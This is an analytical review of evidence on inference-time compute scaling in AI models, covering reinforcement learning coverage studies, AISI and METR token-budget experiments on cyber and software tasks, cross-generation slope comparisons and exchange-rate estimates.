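A common reply to Yue and colleagues is that they tested too little reinforcement learning. ProRL trains models for much longer and includes measures to keep them exploring different solutions. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared two ProRL models with their starting model, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question on most tests. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both it and the starting model solved another 2,388.

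On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's first version succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. The starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, so this experiment compares two reasoning models and can't show how a reasoning model differs from a chat model. A question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts can also move between the categories by chance.

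Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to solutions that sampling can already find, because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems at the limit of a model's ability are the most likely to produce no successful attempts. A model that succeeds on a problem 0.5% of the time gets at least one correct answer in only about 8% of batches of 16 attempts.

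Experiments with tightly controlled training data show that reinforcement learning can nevertheless extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never improved coverage with 128 attempts on problems in that range, which matches the results of Yue and colleagues. But when they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could only occasionally solve, coverage rose on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. They suggest repeating the process, because harder problems become suitable for training as the model improves. If that works at scale, each generation could solve slightly harder problems than the last.

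Other work helps define what "new" means here. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that a small model trained on symbol-rewriting puzzles learned to solve problems that its untrained version rarely solved, even with far more samples. By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy usually stayed near zero when a maths problem needed a different strategy from those in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned to reason in only one direction plateaued, while a model that had seen both directions learned which to use.

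These findings are fairly consistent. On familiar kinds of problem, reinforcement learning mostly lets a model solve in one sample what would otherwise take many. For example, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports 29 school maths problems that a model solved only after training, all of which the base model could solve within 64 samples. On problems a step beyond the earlier training, reinforcement learning can combine known skills into solutions that sampling almost never finds. The objection therefore explains a good part of the gain on checkable problems of moderate difficulty, but not all of it. The largest model in these before-and-after experiments had 32 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how far the much heavier reinforcement learning of leading models has moved the frontier.

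### What to report with a rate

Emadi argues that inference compute is a policy and not just a number of tokens, because two systems can divide the same number of tokens differently between long and short attempts, or between writing answers and checking them. In one of Emadi's invented examples, a system has 12 units of compute and a model that succeeds 20% of the time. With a selector that uses little compute and picks a correct answer 65% of the time when there is one, the system can generate ten answers and returns a correct one 58% of the time. With a selector that uses eight times as much compute but raises that 65% to 95%, the system can generate only six answers but returns a correct one 70% of the time.

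A rate should therefore come with a description of how the system chose its final answer, whether it had access to an answer key, and what the token count includes. Several rates measured before reasoning models differ from later ones in how the final answer was chosen. The rates from Brown and colleagues' repeated sampling are based on coverage, while the estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on single answers. The difference between them is not evidence that the exchange rate rose or fell.

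Emadi also separates two kinds of comparison. Using the same procedure for both models isolates the effect of changing the model, but can put one at a disadvantage if it needs a different procedure. Tuning the procedure separately for each model shows which complete system is better, but the difference can't be attributed to the model alone. The second kind is more useful for drift, provided that testers put similar effort into each generation and tune on different problems from the ones they score. This is because a safety margin has to hold against someone who uses the best method available, which may not be the one from the original test.

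The best method depends on the task. Success at breaking into computer systems is usually easy to check, so testers should give both generations many attempts and a checker. They may then find that much of the gain from reasoning was already available with older models. A novice following instructions for a biological weapon can't easily try a hundred different answers, so for that kind of task the score on a single returned answer is the better guide, and the gain from training is more likely to reflect real drift in the exchange rate.

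## Measurements across generations of AI agents, late 2025 to mid-2026

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested successive generations of AI agents with the same large token budgets and the same simple procedure, and recorded their scores at every budget up to the maximum. These are among the most direct comparisons of capability curves across generations. They measure b_I, the gain from extra inference compute, but not the exchange rate r, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the training compute needed to estimate b_T. If b_I rises from one generation to the next, r rises only if b_T rises by a smaller factor or doesn't rise at all.

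### Larger budgets for cyber tasks

Evaluators usually limit how many turns, tokens, hours or dollars an agent can use on a task. Until late 2025 these limits mattered little, because most agents lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, and a bigger budget mainly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that this was changing. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, each tested models from November 2025 and earlier on part of its own private set of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also used compaction, which condenses an agent's earlier work so that it can continue past the limit on how much text the model can read at once.

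The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times (1 to 1.7 OOM) larger than evaluators typically allow. Older models improved too, but by less. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

Single attempts at this budget were fairly cheap (AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60), but running many tasks several times each is expensive. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls as the budget becomes large enough for agents to finish, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone paying for work. It is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, because agents may solve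 the hardest tasks only with larger budgets.

AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software around them. Models with the same type of software still differed in how well they used large budgets, which suggests that the model matters. There were also too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves and their plateaus could shift with more data.

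### Scores on cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent has to carry out a long operation instead of an isolated task. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested models on a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

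AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later scores, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, though the difference between the two models could easily be chance. An earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did less well, so results can change noticeably between versions under the same model name.

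According to McFadyen and colleagues, three of the five models with published curves for The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it could not get any further. The newest, Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, probably because it had already completed most of the steps. K, the useful range beyond the tested budget, was close to zero for both models despite this difference, so K alone is a poor measure of a model's ability.

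### Seven benchmarks at matched budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues extended the comparison to other fields. Their main experiment covered three generations of models from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The oldest came out in May 2025 and the newest in March 2026. The models attempted five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, a set of tasks on a computer's command line
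- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software
- FrontierMath
- HealthBench, a set of medical conversations (the hard subset)
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects

McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results for two cyber tests, The Last Ones and a suite of 71 narrower tasks that ten models had attempted with up to 50 million tokens each.

In the main experiment, every model ran in the same simple loop with high reasoning effort. Each model made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In the first condition, the model learned whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the second, it received only an acknowledgement. A separate model ended the attempt if the model being tested kept submitting the same answer.

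For the curves, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful from its first correct answer, even if the agent didn't know the answer was correct and later replaced it. This is close to assuming a perfect checker. When they scored only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

The table compares the largest budget with the one that published tests typically use. The last column divides the gain by the number of orders of magnitude between the two budgets.

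| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain | Gain per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | About 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | About 1 point |
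| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the largest budget tested was only 1.4 times the usual maximum. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and the slope is closer to that of FrontierMath, although McFadyen and colleagues describe TerminalBench as having little headroom beyond the usual budget.

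Results on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench were nearly flat. Every model levelled off on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens, and increasing the budget by another 2.8 orders of magnitude made almost no difference, possibly because the questions depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the grading or the software loop may be responsible. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget is already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, so most of the benefit comes before the usual maximum.

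The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 tasks. A gain of 11.7 points means solving about 1.4 more of them, and the gain varied by about 11 points either way. Newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training. The two oldest models levelled off earlier than the others, which is consistent with a growing useful range, but a single task could change that pattern.

### Growth after the first successes

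McFadyen and colleagues also measured how fast each curve rises once a model begins to succeed. They calculated the average gain in success rate for each tenfold increase in tokens, from the budget where the success rate first passes 5% to the plateau or the largest budget tested. This average gain is an estimate of b_I for each model.

They then used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models, to check whether newer models had steeper curves. τ is 1 if the newer model always has the higher value, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if the newer model always has the lower value.

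| Benchmark | Success at the largest budget | Slope after the first successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TerminalBench | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| FrontierMath | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| HealthBench | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The cyber result is strong because the slopes of the ten models follow release order almost perfectly. The other results are much weaker because they cover only six models. With that few, a τ of 0.60 or more in either direction would occur about 14% of the time even if slope were unrelated to release date. On Humanity's Last Exam, newer models scored higher but gained no more from each extra OOM.

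A steeper average slope also doesn't prove that the curve has changed shape. As with AlphaCode, an older model may only have reached the shallow lower part of an S-curve, while a newer model gets further along the same curve. The cause matters little when judging a test with a fixed budget, because in either case the newer model would gain more from tokens beyond that budget.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

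A curve can rise because a model solves new tasks, needs fewer tokens for old ones, or succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks a model "unlocks" by solving them at least twice. Efficiency is the number of output tokens needed to solve an unlocked task, and reliability is the share of attempts on unlocked tasks that succeed.

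For each benchmark, they estimated how these measures depend on a model's release date and a task's difficulty. The reach equation, for example, is

$$u = \alpha + \beta_{\text{gen}}\,g + \beta_{\text{pass}}\,\pi + \beta_{\text{int}}\,g\,\pi + \varepsilon$$

where u is 1 if the model unlocks the task and 0 otherwise, g is the release date, and π is the task's typical success rate among the other models. They scaled the dates so that g increases by 1 from the oldest model to the newest. A coefficient of +0.49 for β_gen therefore means that the newest model is 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to unlock a task of average difficulty. The efficiency coefficients are in OOM of tokens, so −0.60 means a quarter as many.

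| Benchmark | Reach | Efficiency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | +0.49 | −0.60 (0.25 times the tokens) | +0.22 |
| FrontierMath | +0.63 | −0.17 (not significant) | +0.61 |
| TerminalBench | +0.25 | −0.17 (0.67 times) | +0.15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.19 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.22 |
| HealthBench | +0.10 | −0.29 (0.51 times) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.04 | −0.09 (0.81 times) | +0.10 |

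Reach improved on every benchmark. On the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, it improved most on harder tasks, with interaction coefficients (β_int) of −0.76, −0.78 and −0.38, respectively. The coefficients are negative because a higher π means an easier task.

The results on the cyber tasks fit Denain's point that a model can need fewer tokens for old problems and still benefit from large budgets on new ones. The newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens for tasks it could solve, yet all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

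Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens, and this could hide a gain in efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the efficiency analysis using only tasks that every model had unlocked. On the 27 cyber tasks that qualified, the newest model used 40% as many tokens as the oldest. Only four FrontierMath tasks qualified, too few for an estimate.

The significance tests account for uncertainty about which tasks are in each benchmark, but not about which models the researchers chose. With six models from two companies, a single unusual release could produce much of an apparent trend. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

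### Feedback and separate attempts

Running models beyond the usual budget raised their scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were correct and by 8.3 points when they were not. Their b_I was therefore about 8 points per OOM with this feedback and 4 without it. Feedback also significantly improved eventual success on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

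Without feedback, most attempts ended long before the token budget ran out. On each benchmark except TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues stopped at least 92% of attempts because the agent was repeating itself. A larger budget would not have changed those attempts. About a third of the TerminalBench attempts used up their budget, which fits the evidence that the benchmark's curves were still rising.

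A token budget can also be split across several shorter attempts, with a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeds. Splitting the largest budget across ten attempts raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where a longer attempt barely helped, it raised the share of conversations with an above-median score from 50% to 78%. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was 3 to 6 points, and ten attempts did better than one only once the total budget reached at least 5 million tokens.

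On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from separate attempts. Splitting the FrontierMath budget across ten attempts lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. An exchange rate based on repeated sampling could therefore miss much of what these agents gain from a single long attempt.

### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI also expresses its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with an 80% success rate. To keep models comparable over time, AISI normally allowed only 2.5 million tokens per cyber task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models at this budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model changed the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

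In July 2026, AISI compared models' time horizons at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours for the best current models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent frontier model. Among models from the past year, the horizon's upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The steeper trend implies that the effect of the budget grows over time. If the low-budget horizon doubles every D months and the high-budget horizon grows 60% faster on a logarithmic scale, then after t months

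$$\frac{H_{50\text{M}}}{H_{2.5\text{M}}} \propto \frac{2^{1.6t/D}}{2^{t/D}} = 2^{0.6t/D}.$$

The ratio between the two horizons therefore doubles every D/0.6 months. With D = 4.7, it doubles about every 8 months, or grows by a factor of 2.9 per year. At that rate, a ratio of 7 today would have been about 2.4 a year ago and would be about 20 a year from now.

The two published pairs of horizons suggest much slower growth. If the trends hold, the ratio should rise in proportion to the 0.6 power of the low-budget horizon, whatever the value of D. The low-budget horizon triples from 40 minutes to 2 hours between the two pairs, so the ratio should rise by a factor of 3^0.6, or about 1.9.

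| Model | At 2.5 million tokens | At 50 million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6 |
| Current frontier, as published | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 |
| Current frontier, if the ratio had grown from 6 as the trends imply | 2 hours | 23 hours | 11.6 |

We'd expect a rise from 6 to 7 if the high-budget trend were only about 14% steeper. With D = 4.7, the ratio would then double about every 33 months instead of every 8. Rounding could explain the difference only if nearly all four horizons were rounded in the direction that produces it. More likely, the difference arises because each pair describes a single model, and individual models lie above or below a fitted trend. Two pairs aren't enough to overturn a trend fitted to more models, but they make the 8-month figure doubtful.

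D is also uncertain because it comes from models released between late 2024 and February 2026, whereas the 60% figure covers models from the year before July 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after February and were well above the 4.7-month trend. If the low-budget horizon has recently doubled every 4 months, the ratio would double about every 6.7 months.

The 14-hour horizon is probably the least certain of these numbers. When AISI described its narrow cyber tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The later analysis used a different fitting method, but a 14-hour estimate still seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the longest task.

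The low-budget figure is also somewhat uncertain. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only 2 hours at that budget. Failures on shorter tasks could pull the estimate down. The July method may also lower it, because it counts an attempt as failed if it has not succeeded by a given number of tokens. An agent working with a budget of 50 million tokens may use more of them to finish a task than it would with a smaller budget.

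Even so, a ratio of 6 or 7 is large. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, giving a model 20 times the tokens lengthens the tasks it can complete by about as much as 12 or 13 months of model progress at the low budget.

### Why longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also looked at the fewest tokens any agent needed for each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. This minimum grew with the time a skilled human would need, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A fixed token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, even for the most efficient agents.

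This gives a rough limit on how far the ratio between the two horizons could grow. If the tokens a task needs are proportional to human time raised to the power p, then 20 times the tokens would multiply the horizon of a model limited only by its budget by 20^(1/p), which is 20 if p is 1 and about 70 if p is 0.7. On this basis, the ratio of 6 or 7 is far below the limit, and today's agents must also fail on long tasks for reasons other than budget.

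However, AISI also gives rounded examples that suggest a lower limit. In these, a task that takes a person one minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week-long task uses billions. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute and uses about a million times as many tokens, so p would be about 1.8 and the limit only about 5, which current models would already have reached. The growth of the ratio depends on which figures are closer to the truth, and these examples are too rough to settle that.

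Redwood Research would attribute part of the gap between the horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens to larger tasks, not to inference scaling. It suspected that new models contributed to progress during 2025 mostly in ways other than improving the returns to inference. It thought there were some exceptions, probably including the methods behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

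### METR's results on software tasks

METR, which measures time horizons mainly on software tasks, found much less benefit from large budgets. In November 2025, it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had yet used. The model used the tokens productively, but the gain beyond 5 million was modest. METR concluded that the models it had compared were unlikely to benefit from a larger budget.

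METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found the same with Claude Opus 4.5. METR mainly wanted to see whether AI companies' own coding software would get better results than its own simpler loops, and found no clear difference. Because Opus 4.5's curve hadn't fully levelled off with Anthropic's software, METR raised the token budget from 8 million to 32 million. In preliminary results, the time horizon barely changed.

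Opus 4.5 was also in AISI's comparison, where it was still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and at 50 million on the cyber tasks. Differences between model generations can't explain that contrast, so the cause must be the tasks or the test procedures.

The length of the tasks that a model can do may be part of the answer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 40 minutes. If an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, a budget of 5 million tokens would cover a good share of the tasks within the model's ability, and extra tokens would mostly go to tasks that it couldn't do. A larger budget would matter more for a model that could handle tasks lasting days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so its current tasks are not well suited to testing this.

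*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by joelbkr and others at METR, describes early tests on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. The researchers expected scores to level off quickly as they added more attempts, but scores kept rising. Single attempts usually did level off. The gains came from making many attempts and keeping the best, which works on RE-Bench because an agent can typically see its score as it goes.

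The post also points out that agents often don't use their full budget. On PostTrainBench, which gives agents 10 hours to improve a language model, some stopped after 2 to 4 hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. A flat curve can therefore mean that an agent stopped early. The post says METR is still unsure about the limits of using more tokens.

### MirrorCode

The largest budgets so far come from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and study some example tests. To succeed, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden tests, which are about a third of the total.

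Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions of gotree passed all but one of 2,001 tests, so Epoch AI calls them near-perfect. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

The main study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, and more for the largest programs. Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days for its public leaderboard. That token limit is 4,000 times the 2.5 million tokens that AISI used to track time horizons, or 3.6 orders of magnitude more.

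Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that agents produced at least one perfect version of 17 of the 25 programs. Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI and METR say that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

These results show that agents can make use of hundreds of millions of tokens or more on some tasks, but not how much performance improves with each tenfold increase. The improvement over the previous year's models could come from a higher level of performance at a given token budget, a steeper slope, or a longer range over which extra tokens help. The models have probably also seen the source code of many of these programs in training, since it is open source. Epoch AI looked for signs of memorisation and found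 that agents had rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed to rebuild others with them. It doesn't think memorisation explains most of the results, but it can't rule out some effect.

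## Whether the slope or the useful range is moving: the evidence of 2026

On cyber tasks, newer agents gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens than older ones did, and AISI concluded that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute. But in August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by release date on four benchmarks where models only answer questions, and found that the useful range had generally grown, while the slope had neither risen nor fallen consistently.

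### Half-year comparisons on question benchmarks

The scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks on a large number of models. The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and AA Long Context Reasoning, which asks questions about long documents. To estimate the slopes, Ruiloba Portilla did the following for each benchmark:

1. Group the models by the half-year of their release, and sort their runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used.
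2. Average the ten best scores in each band.
3. Fit a straight line to those averages against the logarithm of tokens, stopping at the peak score.

The curves moved upward over time, so later models scored higher with the same number of tokens. The slopes showed no general trend. They fell steadily on AIME and fluctuated on the other benchmarks. On all four benchmarks, they dropped between the first and second halves of 2024, which is odd because the first reasoning model came out in the second half. One possible reason is that earlier chat models all wrote fairly short answers, so a line fitted to them covers a narrow range of tokens and could easily be too steep.

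Ruiloba Portilla measured the useful range as the number of tokens used by the best-scoring run in each half-year. This number generally increased, except on the long-context benchmark. The measure is fragile because it depends on a single run. On AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the maximum number of tokens used by any run also rose in every period, so the best-scoring run's count could rise further. The growth on GPQA Diamond is more convincing because the maximum there fell slightly. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the best score.

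The post describes its slopes inconsistently. The main analysis finds no general trend, the policy discussion mentions steepening on some benchmarks, and the appendix mentions it on most. The main analysis's description fits the reported results best.

Any curve that rises with the logarithm of tokens shows diminishing returns. The diminishing returns in every period, which Ruiloba Portilla finds somewhat reassuring, are therefore weaker evidence that inference has limits than the plateaus are. The plateaus have been moving to larger budgets.

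### The rate re-estimated

The post also gives a new estimate of the exchange rate, based on how many tokens models with different training compute need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 OOM of inference for 1 OOM of training, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 OOM.

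| Basis | Inference worth 1 OOM of training | r | Training that 100 times the inference is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's stated figure | 1.4 OOM | 0.71 | 27 times |
| The post's token counts | 1.16 OOM | 0.86 | 53 times |

The second row probably fits the data better. Someone may have written a factor of 14 as 1.4 OOM, though the post doesn't explain how the figure was derived. Either value is within the range of 0.5 to 1 that earlier experiments suggested.

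The data are too rough to choose between the two figures with confidence. The bands of training compute are half an OOM wide, so two groups nominally 1 OOM apart could be 0.5 to 1.5 OOM apart. With the measured token counts, r would then be between 0.43 and 1.3. Training compute is also an estimate for most closed models. The bands mix models from different dates, and better training methods in one band would change the number of tokens needed independently of compute. On the long-context benchmark, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1 OOM more tokens than those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, which gives an r of about 1.

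None of this shows whether r has changed over time. Ruiloba Portilla calls the estimate a snapshot and says that tracking the ratio would require repeated measurements in the same training-compute bands, which the dataset doesn't have. The data are also too sparse to show whether returns to inference have changed among models with similar training compute.

### Why the agent studies can differ

The question benchmarks need far fewer tokens than AISI's cyber tasks. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the token counts above cover one pass through the benchmark, they average about 560 and 8,000 tokens per question. AISI's cyber agents could use 50 million tokens on one task, about 6,000 times the larger figure. Questions that take a few thousand tokens to answer can't be used to measure whether a model has become better at using the next few million.

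The two kinds of study agree on the one benchmark they share. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models scored higher but gained no more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens, even with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. This makes it more likely that differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Redwood Research's distinction is also relevant, because some of an agent's gain from a larger budget comes from attempting longer tasks, which a set of short questions doesn't include.

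The method of analysis also affects the measured slope. McFadyen and colleagues followed each model's own curve as its budget grew, while Ruiloba Portilla drew lines through the best results of many models. Suppose two models each gain 10 points per OOM. One scores 50% with 1,000 tokens per question, and the other, which is better trained, scores 70% with 10,000. A line through the two results rises by 20 points per OOM, twice the slope of either model. If the better model had used fewer tokens, the line would have sloped downward. Taking the ten best runs in each band adds another distortion, since a band with 40 runs will usually have a better top ten than a band with 12.

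Counting in tokens could exaggerate the growth in range. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking by a factor of 0.58 per year relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute. At that rate, a model released two years after another with the same training compute would have about a third as many active parameters. A tenfold increase in the token budget at peak score would then be a 3.4-fold increase in FLOP.

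### Scores that cannot pass 100%

The ceiling on scores can also make slopes appear to fall. One way to correct for this is to measure progress in log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where p is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7. Suppose each tenfold increase in tokens does this for a model that starts at 50%:

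| Inference compute | Log-odds | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 0 | 50% | |
| 10 times | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 100 times | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

An older model that goes from 50% to 73% with ten times the tokens has a slope of 23 points per OOM. A newer model that goes from 88% to 95% has a slope of 7, although the extra tokens improved its odds by the same factor. This effect could explain the steady fall in slope on AIME, where scores were already high in 2025, and it could also hide a real increase in how well models use inference.

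Many OpenAI reasoning models have similar slopes on ARC-AGI-1, which allows a comparison between generations in the middle of the range. On reasoning-heavy benchmarks, scores commonly climb from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute. That is 30 points per OOM, or 1.39 in log-odds. At the same log-odds slope, ten times the compute would take a model from 80% to 94%, a gain of only 14 points. The leaderboard measures inference in dollars per task, but a uniform fall in price moves a curve sideways without changing its slope. The similar slopes therefore suggest that the level changes from one OpenAI model to the next. This pattern isn't general, since some combinations of model and method level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

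Log-odds can also mislead near the maximum score, where a single lucky answer can look like a large gain. On AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, going from 28 correct answers to 29 adds 0.73 to the log-odds. It is safer to compare how many tokens two models need for the same score, as in the GPQA Diamond estimate of r, because the ceiling affects both models equally.

### Larger models and token efficiency

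Ruiloba Portilla concludes that models with more training compute need fewer tokens to reach a given score. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this efficiency in individual solutions. It tested five models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The models did four simple tasks, with sizes n from 2 to 500: adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets match, finding whether a string of n binary digits has an even number of ones, and picking one item from a list of n.

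A model's chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the task grew:

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here p₀ is the chance of success on the smallest tasks, p_∞ is the chance on very large ones (about 50% where a model can guess), and ν sets how quickly success falls between them. For addition, ν rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters to the power 0.69. A model with ten times the parameters could therefore handle sums about five times as long.

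Larger models did not systematically give shorter correct answers to problems of a given size. For picking an item from a list, output length scaled with the number of parameters to an estimated power of −0.03 (95% interval −0.32 to 0.25). Larger models may have been slightly more efficient at the binary-digit task and slightly less efficient at the bracket task.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. A larger model can reach 70% on a benchmark with a smaller budget because it solves more of the problems, even if each solution is as long as before. The useful range can also grow with model size even if efficiency doesn't. On the list task, output length grew roughly as n^0.55. If that also held for addition, a model with ten times the parameters would solve problems five times as large, with solutions about 2.4 times as long. A test with a fixed token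 budget might then cut off the larger model on the hardest problems it could solve.

This evidence comes from one generation and one unusual family. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that none of the models went through reinforcement learning of its own. The largest was also built on Llama rather than Qwen. *When2Think* (2026) found the opposite with the Olmo-3 family, whose 32-billion-parameter models were more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter ones and used fewer tokens on GSM-Plus, a set of school maths problems. At both sizes, versions trained with reinforcement learning used more tokens than versions trained only on examples. So a change in token use between generations could easily come from the training method rather than the amount of compute.

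### Compute extrapolation

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay published by Forethought in November, offers a reason to expect the useful range to grow. It distinguishes models that benefit from extra inference only up to the amounts they used in training from models that keep improving beyond those amounts, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

Under Tillman's definition, a model shows compute extrapolation if the same method of using inference keeps improving its performance beyond a threshold of N FLOP. N is set so that training tasks using no more than N FLOP apiece together account for 99% of total training compute. Tillman uses this threshold instead of the largest amount of compute used on any training task because one exceptionally long task could change that maximum, and so the result, even though the model would have learned very little from it.

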